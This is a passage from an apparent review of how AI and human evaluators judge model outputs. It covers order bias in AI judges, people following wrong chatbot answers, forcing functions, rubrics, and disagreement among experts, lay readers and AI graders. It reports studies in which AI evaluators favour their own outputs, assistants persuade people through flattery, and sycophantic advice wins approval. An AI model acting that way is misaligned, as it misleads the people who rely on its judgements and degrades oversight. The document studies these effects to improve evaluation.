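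Many studies count a pair as a tie if the evaluator changes its choice when the order is reversed. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) used this rule to compare two systems that write empathetic replies. An AI evaluator judged 500 pairs in both orders, and between 38 and 66 percent ended as ties, depending on the criterion. The ties include pairs that the evaluator called equal both times as well as pairs where it reversed its choice, so the tie rate does not show how similar the replies were. On relevance, the new system won 29.8 percent of all pairs and the old one won 18.2 percent. Without the ties, the new system won 62 percent, which sounds more decisive because it leaves out over half of the pairs.

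Discarding verdicts that change with the order of the outputs can make the remaining verdicts more accurate. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) describes a model that judged which of several images was best for each prompt. It chose the same image in every order for only 46 percent of prompts. On those prompts its advantage over random choice was 0.123, compared with 0.047 across all prompts. These figures imply that it did no better than chance on the rest. Discarding the inconsistent verdicts therefore removed unreliable choices, but it left the developer without a verdict on more than half of the prompts, probably the harder ones.

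Averaging the results from both orders keeps every pair, but choices made by position pull the average towards 50 percent. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions 63 percent of the time overall, but 83 percent of the time among pairs where it made the same choice in both orders. The lower figure includes choices made by position and the higher one leaves out the closest comparisons, so neither is simply the true rate.

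Scoring each output separately removes the effect of placing one on the left and the other on the right. It may also suit AI evaluators, because a request with one response is shorter and easier to process than a request with two. But the evaluator can't compare the outputs directly, and two that both score 6 out of 7 may differ in ways that a side-by-side reading would reveal. Scores also depend on the rating scale. Agrawal and Mamidi found that changing the scale moved scores up or down but often preserved the ranking, so developers should be wary of comparing scores from different rubrics.

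None of these remedies deals with carry-over from one item to the next. An evaluator who has just read a terrible answer may be generous to the next one, whether they score answers one at a time or in pairs. Ai and colleagues shuffled the comparisons for each person and never showed the same advertised product twice in a row. Shuffling spreads carry-over across the items but doesn't remove it. Carry-over is simpler to prevent with AI evaluators, because a developer can start a new conversation for every item. Vitali and Banaji deliberately kept the earlier questions in the conversation, so those questions could affect later answers.

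Carry-over from one output to the next may be weak in some tasks. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels suggested by an AI model. Three wrong suggestions at the start had little or no effect on how they treated later ones. However, that task had objectively correct labels, so the result may not apply to evaluators judging tone, who have less to check their judgements against.

### Could an order effect express indifference?

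Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, propose that a model that always picks "A" may still have coherent preferences. It may be using "A" to express indifference because the request forces it to choose. When they asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car, it picked whichever was option A. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. They also found that treating "always A" as a 50–50 preference made models' other choices easier to predict.

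Averaging both orders is sensible in such cases, but the evidence does not show that the model is using "A" to express anything, because an ordinary bias would produce the same pattern. In the logistic model above, an order advantage of 2 gives the first of two equally attractive options an 88 percent chance of winning, while an option with a lead of 4 would win at least 88 percent of the time in either position. The bias would therefore decide close contests and hardly affect the others, as happens in GPT-4o's choices.

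Offering a tie is a better test, because an indifferent model then doesn't need a substitute for one. Ai and colleagues told their eight models to choose "Tie" whenever they were uncertain or the difference was minor. On overall preference, no model chose it in more than about 4 percent of comparisons, yet the models changed between 13 and 45 percent of their verdicts when the order was reversed. This counts against indifference as a general explanation, though it may still be the right one for the older models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

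An AI evaluator may consistently rate two outputs as equally good even though one is worse. If it overlooks the dose, for example, it might rate a polished answer recommending 8 tablets a day the same as one recommending 12, and pick whichever came first. Recording a tie would then hide a dangerous error. To find such failures, a developer could include pairs in which one output contains a known mistake and check that the evaluator rejects that output whether it comes first or second.

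## Can the procedure make evaluators think before they accept an AI answer?

An evaluator who would normally notice a wrong dose may miss it after reading a chatbot's confident answer, because the answer acts as an anchor. Developers can try to prevent this by changing the procedure, for instance by asking evaluators to write down their own answer first. Such a change can affect both wrongful acceptance (approving a wrong answer) and wrongful rejection (turning down a right one).

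### Following a wrong assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how people use an AI assistant that is sometimes wrong. Their three experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, and each person got seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a GPT-4o chatbot. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

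People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. These figures include the puzzles on which they didn't consult the chatbot, which were about half of the total. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 on a 100-point scale, and people who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

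Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People followed the chatbot's wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time, but that figure overstates the harm, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, and people consulted it on 52.8 percent of them. If it had no effect when they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did (14.3 / 0.528), which is still a large effect.

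### Time limits, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent, but it did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. They followed it 72.3 percent of the time with the limit and 74.6 percent without it. People under the limit who rejected the advice often failed to find the right answer themselves. Removing a deadline is therefore useful in general, but it may do little to reduce evaluators' reliance on the AI.

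The third experiment had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and immediately learned whether their answer was right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved.

| Chatbot | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Among people who consulted the chatbot, reward and feedback reduced wrongful acceptance from 80.0 to 57.7 percent and wrongful rejection from 12.4 to 7.8 percent. Wrong chatbot answers still lowered accuracy compared with having no chatbot, by 11.7 percentage points without reward and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. This comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. The design also cannot separate the effect of the monetary reward from that of the feedback.

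*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about feedback. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often the assistant persuaded participants in the fifth.

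When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, not a statistically significant difference. People had not learned to distrust the assistant after four bad arguments in a row. An evaluator who never learns which answers were wrong could approve a model's errors for months without becoming more suspicious of it.

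### How far do the puzzle results carry?

Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer are unusual, and a chatbot that repeats that answer may just confirm what people already thought. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) avoided this problem by asking about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI model they used nearly always got these questions wrong. Their five experiments included 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question.

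In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent when they could consult it. In another, access to AI advice cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 percent, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one raised accuracy with AI to 17 percent, but people still hardly ever declined to answer.

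These results also address a second limitation of Shaw and Nave's work. Their participants chose when to consult the chatbot, and those who did may have been less able to solve the puzzles or less interested in them. Evaluators have to judge the AI's answer, so they don't have this choice. When Marcoccia and colleagues showed the advice automatically in their last experiment, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35 to 1 percent without payment and from 39 to 7 percent with it. So giving evaluators a "cannot tell" button may not be enough. It would probably be more informative to ask them, before they see the chatbot's answer, whether they know the correct dose.

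Trusting the AI may have been reasonable in both studies. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than people would expect of a commercial chatbot on short puzzles. Even so, people with access to it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, slightly more than those working alone. Following it was a reasonable way to get answers, but an evaluator who follows a model this way provides no independent check on it.

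Shaw and Nave interpret their findings as evidence for a third system of thought, alongside intuition and reflection, that operates outside the brain. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where they work, they think this "System 3" influences today's decisions as much as the other two. Jim Shimabukuro, in a commentary written with help from the AI model Claude, objects that the theory has not been shown to predict anything beyond what automation bias, the familiar tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, already predicts.

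That objection seems right, because De Neys's formula for uncertainty can explain the result without a third system. Suppose someone's intuition for "10 cents" has a strength of 0.7 and their intuition for "5 cents" has a strength of 0.4. Their uncertainty is 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.6 in the earlier example, so they stop to think. If a chatbot's endorsement raises "10 cents" to 0.9, uncertainty falls to 0.5 and they accept that answer. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender when people follow a wrong answer, but someone could have worked through the puzzle and made the same mistake.

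Some people resisted wrong advice better than others. Across the three experiments, a person one standard deviation higher in trust in AI had about 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. The odds were about half as high for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition (how much people enjoy effortful thinking) and about a third as high for each additional standard deviation of fluid intelligence. In the second experiment alone, though, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence reliably predicted whether people followed the chatbot.

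### Answering with help and grading an answer

In most studies of reliance on AI, people answer questions with an AI's help. Evaluators instead have to decide whether the AI's answer is good. They may start out more suspicious because their job is to find faults. But an evaluator who doesn't know the daily limit for paracetamol has the same reason as a patient to trust the chatbot's answer about it.

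Wrongful rejection also matters more in grading. A patient who ignores good advice may find the same information on the packet, while an evaluator who marks down a good answer teaches the model to avoid it. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, an evaluator's overall error rate is

*w* × wrongful acceptance rate + (1 − *w*) × wrongful rejection rate.

Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are wrong. A procedure that cuts the share of wrong answers an evaluator accepts from 60 to 40 percent prevents two errors. If it also raises the share of the 90 right answers the evaluator rejects from 5 to 8 percent, it adds 2.7 errors, making the evaluator slightly less accurate overall. The developer might still prefer the procedure for medical advice, where accepting a dangerous dose is worse than rejecting a safe one.

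### Recording one's own answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's conclusions with each X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis for each one, then saw the AI's conclusions and could change their minds.

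The AI marked a finding with a red triangle when it estimated the likelihood at 60 percent or more. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 20 percent of the findings just below this threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. Among those who diagnosed first, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. All the radiologists could also see the AI's exact estimate, so the triangle added little information. The larger jump in the first group therefore suggests that those radiologists were anchoring on the triangle.

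Recording a diagnosis first did not make the radiologists more accurate overall. They were right on 90 percent of findings, compared with 91 percent for the other group and 94 percent for the AI alone. The error rates below are for findings on which experts seldom disagree, where the correct diagnosis is therefore most reliable.

| Error | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful acceptance | 38% | 34% |
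| Wrongful rejection | 4% | 6% |

If these differences are real, recording a diagnosis first prevents 4 errors for every 100 wrong AI conclusions and adds 2 for every 100 right ones. It would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, though with so few radiologists, the true threshold could be very different. The procedure took no extra time on average. Both groups spent a little over three minutes per X-ray, but those who diagnosed first found the AI less useful.

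They also rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. Those 70 were about 5 percent of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. Evaluators may anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's, which protects them from the AI's mistakes but leaves their own uncorrected.

Jones and colleagues' participants also recorded their answers first, but when they received no feedback, a consistently wrong assistant still persuaded them about half the time. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The radiologists had years of experience and saw only marks and percentages, while the students discussed difficult questions with an assistant that argued back. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people more than a bare statement of the assistant's answer did. An evaluator who can ask the model to defend its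 answer may therefore need more protection than one who only reads the answer.

For grading, this procedure suits questions with a short, definite answer. An evaluator could write "8 tablets, 4 grams" before opening the chatbot's reply, and would then see at once that 12 tablets doesn't match. If they wrote "don't know", the developer could ask them to look up the limit or give the question to someone else. The procedure is riskier for a condolence message or an essay, because a good answer might look nothing like the one the evaluator had in mind.

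### Delays and prompts that force thought

Recording an answer is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts people so that they think before going on. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared it with two others. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour but less carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time suggested what to replace.

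Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes the AI's confidence level. In the forcing designs, participants either made their own choice first, had to click to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to replace.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
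|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced wrongful acceptance by 16 percentage points but barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so these figures imply that when it was right, participants were correct about 72 percent of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67 percent with a forcing design. Participants with a forcing design seem to have rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still did much better than either group.

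Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so a simple delay may work about as well as asking evaluators for their own answer first. Participants found these designs more complex than immediate suggestions, but no more mentally demanding. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM, in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, that professionals in fields such as medicine may accept this kind of friction, while ordinary users tend to abandon systems that demand effort. A developer can require paid evaluators to follow a procedure, but can't require this of visitors to a public leaderboard.

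The timing of a delay may matter. Buçinca and colleagues' participants waited before they saw the AI's suggestion, so they could form their own opinion first. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers waited 20 seconds with both answers in front of them, and still penalised brevity more than major factual errors. That experiment had no group without a wait, so it does not show that the delay was useless, but evaluators can easily spend the extra time on an answer's style rather than its accuracy.

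Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing people as evaluators. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Participants rated whether the work was ready to use, answered one, both or neither of two prompts, then rated the work again and wrote feedback. One prompt asked what the AI had assumed at a particular step of its plan. The other asked which step mattered most and what would happen if it failed.

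The prompt about assumptions produced more accurate feedback and less wrongful acceptance than the prompt about a failed step, which the paper's summary presents as a success for the assumptions prompt. But neither prompt was significantly better than no prompt on either measure, and the differences in wrongful rejection could also have been due to chance. Participants' opinions of a procedure were a poor guide to how well it worked, since they found the assumptions prompt less demanding than answering both prompts but rated the combination more helpful.

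In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions prompt made accurate feedback less likely than no prompt did. The analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and implies that people did better on tasks with planted errors, although the raw results show that they did worse. Everyone worked on the same five tasks, so adjusting for individual differences should not make the harder ones appear easier. The researchers may have coded accurate and inaccurate feedback the wrong way round. If so, the analysis would support the assumptions prompt, but as published the study gives developers little reason to adopt it.

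Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with 12 other people suggest how such a prompt might help. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the material it was given. Both prompts also led people to return to source documents they had barely looked at. For the paracetamol answer, a prompt such as "What daily limit does this answer assume?" would direct an evaluator to the important number, whereas "Think carefully before you rate" would not.

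### Rubrics and written reasons

A rubric can do the same job more directly. If one criterion requires the answer to give a limit of no more than 4 grams a day, the evaluator does not need to remember the limit or suspect an error. This should reduce wrongful acceptance of errors that the rubric's writers foresaw. It could increase wrongful acceptance of other errors, because an evaluator who has ticked every box may feel that the checking is finished. A rubric can also cause wrongful rejection if a good answer solves the problem in a way the writers didn't expect.

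The wording of the criteria probably matters more than their number. Asking for a separate accuracy score did not significantly help Wu and Aji's crowdworkers. With a criterion such as "Is the answer accurate?", the evaluator still has to find the mistake. Criteria that name a fact or calculation to check take more work to write, but experts can write them once for many evaluators.

Asking for written reasons leaves more of the work to the evaluator. Ghosh and colleagues required every participant to write feedback and offered a bonus for high quality, but participants still missed planted errors. The study had no comparison group that wrote nothing, so it cannot show how much writing helped. If Haidt is right, writing reasons after reaching a verdict mainly adds effort.

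A developer could instead ask evaluators for evidence before they rate an answer, such as a copy of the sentence that states the dose and a note of where they checked the limit. This would take time on every answer, including the correct ones, so it makes most sense where a mistake would be dangerous.

### AI-written critiques

A second model can read an answer and list its faults for the evaluator. This could save a lot of effort, because it is easier to confirm that 12 tablets of 500 mg contain 6 grams than to notice that the total needs checking. But the critique is also an AI output, and the evaluator may accept it as readily as the original answer.

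Jones and colleagues found that their assistants were more persuasive for true claims than for false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. A critic that wrongly attacks a good answer might therefore persuade evaluators about as well as one that correctly attacks a bad answer. More text from an AI also does not necessarily lead to more checking. Communications of the ACM describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

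Many of a critic's objections can be mistaken even when the critic is fairly good. Suppose 10 of every 100 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. It will object to 8 wrong answers and 9 right ones, so more than half of its objections will be mistaken. An evaluator who always follows the critic will accept 2 wrong answers and reject 9 right ones, making 11 errors, compared with 10 for an evaluator who approves every answer.

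The critic is more useful if evaluators can tell good objections from bad ones, so it should point to a specific sentence and give a reason they can check, such as the tablet calculation or a quotation from the packet. Evaluators could also record a rating before reading the critique, which would show how often the critique changed a right verdict to a wrong one. To measure this, a developer would need to include some false critiques of good answers as well as true critiques of bad ones.

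## Do experts, lay people and AI evaluators reach different verdicts?

A developer can count wrongful acceptances only if it knows which answers are wrong. It can look up the dose limit for paracetamol, but not whether a short story is moving or a research proposal deserves four months of work. For outputs like these, researchers usually compare evaluators with one another and treat one group's verdicts as the standard for the rest.

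Evaluators can disagree because one of them knows something the other doesn't, such as the tablet limit. They can also know the same facts but value different things, as when one wants a brief answer and the other a thorough one. Some disagreement is only noise, because an evaluator misread the answer, lost concentration or guessed. Experiments could separate these causes. Supplying the fact should end a disagreement caused by missing knowledge, and asking the same people again should expose noise, because their verdicts will change. A disagreement that remains after both tests is probably about values. Few studies run either test, so researchers often have to infer the cause.

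### Creative writing

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same task to 28 expert writers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated lay readers recruited online. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by an MFA-trained writer and one by an AI model, both imitating a famous author such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. They chose which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style, without knowing which one was by AI.

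Some of the AI excerpts came from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which were given the same instructions as the human writers. Others came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on one author's complete works.

The paper reports odds ratios, which look more extreme than the percentages behind them. If readers pick the AI excerpt with probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) for the AI excerpt and (1 − *p*)/*p* for the human one, so the odds ratio is [*p*/(1 − *p*)]². For writing quality, the experts' odds ratio for prompted AI was 0.13, which by this formula means they chose the AI excerpt about 27 percent of the time. The table converts the other ratios in the same way.

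| AI excerpt | Question | Experts chose AI | Lay readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted only | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

Experts and lay readers reached opposite verdicts on the quality of prompted AI writing, but both groups preferred the fine-tuned writing. A finding that experts reject AI prose may therefore not hold for AI prose produced in a different way.

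The experts seem to have reacted to something that lay readers missed or didn't mind. An AI-text detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to reject the prompted excerpts that the detector rated most AI-like, and clichés explained about 16 percent of that tendency. Lay readers showed this tendency much less. The disagreement was about knowledge if they didn't recognise the clichés, or about values if they did and enjoyed the writing anyway. Researchers could test which it was by marking the clichés and asking the lay readers to choose again.

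The experts also agreed with one another much more often. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.58 for style and 0.41 for quality when judging prompted AI, while lay readers scored 0.10 and 0.08. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected lay readers to agree less because the public has diverse tastes, but lay readers who skimmed the excerpts would also produce low figures. The experts' agreement may reflect shared taste as well as skill, since they came from similar programmes and had written the human excerpts themselves, though nobody judged their own.

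Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's earlier study, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), tested only lay readers. It used poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and other lay readers rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that people mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI. The model is now very old, and the study could not show whether training in poetry would have changed the verdict.

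Readers can check judgements of style against Atwood's own writing, but the only standard for quality in these studies is what readers prefer.

### An AI evaluator among readers who disagree

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared an AI evaluator with seven undergraduates studying English or psychology. They judged 60 pairs of 400- to 600-word stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from an ordinary model (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The students chose the better story on five qualities, including empathy and authenticity, and then overall. The AI evaluator, a combination of Llama and Qwen models, scored each story separately on the same five qualities.

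The AI evaluator's average score favoured the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs. The students gave the reasoning models 55.2 percent of their overall votes. They preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o about 60 percent of the time but slightly preferred DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1. Individual students voted for the reasoning models between 37 and 80 percent of the time, so even the student who favoured them most did so much less often than the AI evaluator.

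The AI evaluator's earlier results gave no sign of this. On 97 older stories, its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.65. But those stories differed widely in quality, which made them easier to judge, and people had largely agreed about them. On the new pairs, two students made the same choice 53.8 percent of the time, where chance would have produced 50 percent. Checking the evaluator against other AI evaluators would not have revealed the problem either, because all five configurations the researchers tried favoured the reasoning models.

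It is harder to say that the AI evaluator was wrong. It gave higher engagement scores to stories with shorter sentences, a seemingly superficial preference that the students' overall choices also tended to show. The students agreed so little that there was hardly a shared human verdict for it to match, and its clearest failure was to present a contested question as settled.

Some of the students' disagreement was probably about values. In their written comments, they stressed different things, such as a clear plot or immediate emotion, and each student's overall choices followed some of the five qualities more closely than others. But the students had to choose even when they had no preference, which adds noise. The researchers describe the patterns as exploratory, and seven readers are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

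### Moral advice

The best-known studies of AI moral advice surveyed only lay people. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with replies from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. American raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. In another part of the research, people also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans.

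*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 2024) had compared GPT-4 with weaker human writers. A representative sample of 299 American adults read explanations of why certain acts were or were not wrong, some written by GPT-4 and some by undergraduates. They rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning that a computer had written some of the explanations, they identified these more often than chance would predict. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised the AI's explanations because they seemed better than a person's.

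Neither study compared lay evaluators with expert ones. Appiah was an expert, but members of the public judged his advice. A headline that AI gives better moral advice than an ethicist would therefore need evidence that the public can recognise better moral advice. The word "perceived" in the title of Dillion and colleagues' paper matters because a high rating for correctness shows only that readers thought the advice was correct.

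Developers can use approval to gauge whether people are likely to accept advice, and clear, considerate advice that people accept may do more good than wise advice that they ignore. But people tend to approve of advice that takes their side, as they did in the experiments on sycophancy. This risk was probably smaller with Dillion and colleagues' raters, because they were reading about other people's problems.

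A panel of ethicists would also give verdicts that are open to dispute. Philosophers' verdicts on the trolley problem shifted with the order of the cases, so some of the disagreement between ethicists and the public could come from inconsistency in the ethicists' own judgements. Some would also come from values, since two people can understand a dilemma equally well and still weigh loyalty and honesty differently. Ethicists would have the clearest advantage in noticing what a reply leaves out, such as a person whom the decision would harm. A developer could ask lay evaluators what a reply leaves out, then check whether their ratings change once they have an answer.

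### Professional work

In HealthBench, some physicians write the criteria that define a good answer, and some judge whether a given answer meets them. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, so an answer can gain marks for useful advice and lose them for dangerous advice (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

OpenAI published physicians' decisions on whether responses met 34 criteria that apply across many conversations. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, the set contains 60,896 decisions on 29,511 responses, or about two for each.

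Researchers compare graders on this set with a score called macro F1. For the verdict "met", they double the number of items that both graders marked "met" and divide by the total number of "met" marks the two graders gave. They do the same for "not met" and average the two results. A grader therefore can't score well by giving every item the same verdict. If answers meet 90 of 100 criteria and a grader marks all 100 as met, the grader agrees with the correct verdict 90 percent of the time but scores 2 × 90 / (90 + 100) = 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", an average of 0.47.

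*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, compares AI evaluators with physicians on 52 of the original cases. The AI evaluators agreed with the physicians slightly less (0.667 to 0.674) than the physicians agreed with one another (0.728), and all of these scores were well below the maximum of 1.

Two physicians who graded Japanese cases had an agreement score of 0.756 on 911 items. When researchers converted their grades into a score for each case, the two physicians' scores differed by an average of 0.235, nearly a quarter of the available points. After the disagreements were resolved, the final verdicts had agreement scores of 0.858 with one physician's first grades and 0.898 with the other's.

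Deciding whether an answer meets a stated criterion depends less on values than choosing a favourite story does. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably about interpretation, such as whether "see a doctor if this gets worse" satisfies a criterion about urgent care, and some must be carelessness. Values affect HealthBench earlier, when physicians decide what to put in the criteria and how many points each is worth. Agreement about whether an answer met the criteria does not show how many other physicians would have written different criteria.

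OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of that choice to the grader. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing, and experienced professionals compared the finished work without being told who or what had produced it. The graders could consider appearance and style as well as correctness. In the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the right answer is the work an expert in that occupation prefers.

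To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 for the AI's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so if one expert prefers the AI's work and another calls it a tie, they get half credit. Agreement averaged 70.8 percent between experts and 65.7 percent between experts and an AI evaluator. Half credit slightly inflates these figures, because a grader who called everything a tie would still score at least 50 percent.

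What 70.8 percent means depends on why experts disagree. Suppose, ignoring ties, that every comparison has one right answer, that each expert finds it with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.708.

This gives *a* ≈ 0.82. An AI evaluator that agrees with such experts 65.7 percent of the time would be correct about 74 percent of the time, and a majority of three experts about 92 percent. On these assumptions, hiring more experts removes much of the problem.

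If the experts have different values, the calculation doesn't describe anything real, and a majority only shows which preference is more common. GDPval provides some evidence of this. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. An accountant who cares most about the figures and one who has to show the slides to a client could reasonably choose different work.

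The AI evaluator was based on GPT-5 and agreed less with the experts when judging strong OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own outputs. The human comparisons were not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that experts might also have recognised other models by their style.

HealthBench and GDPval both compare experts with AI evaluators but leave out lay people, so they cannot show how much accuracy a developer would lose by having a careful person with no medical training apply a physician's rubric.

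### Research proposals

Research judgement is a hard test for AI evaluators because it may take years to find out whether a judgement was right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Most models' results could not be distinguished from guessing.

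The labels came from ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. They judged 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each group of three. Each researcher scored the proposals alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and could revise the scores. The test keeps only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale and was strongly confident about after the discussion. The answer counted as correct is therefore one confident researcher's preference, which others often but not always share.

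To estimate how well people would do, the researchers took a score for each proposal from someone in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. The estimate was 83 percent on 50 pairs of proposals where the same outside researcher had scored both. With only 92 pairs, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

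Before any filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. The final 77 percent therefore describes the clearest cases and does not show that two safety researchers will usually agree about an ordinary pair of proposals.

After researchers discussed their judgements with a colleague, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose from 59 to 68 percent among strongly confident judgements, but slipped from 53 to 49 percent across all judgements. Discussion seems to have made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree, without raising agreement overall. The numbers are small, with the 68 percent based on 65 comparisons. Averaging two partners' original scores did not raise agreement, which suggests that the conversations did more than pool the partners' views.

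Baig and colleagues also recorded the conversations, so theirs is the only study here with direct evidence about why experts disagreed. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work in new settings | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
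| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear whether the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading and confusing text, which are mostly noise, account for 23 percent of the disagreements. Missing knowledge and different expectations account for 32 percent, although nobody yet knows whose expectations are right. The 21 percent about how to weigh different criteria come closest to a disagreement about values. These shares depend on how an AI model interpreted the conversations and on the reasons people gave, which may not be what produced their scores. Even so, a developer that treated all expert disagreement as a difference of opinion would preserve many reading errors.

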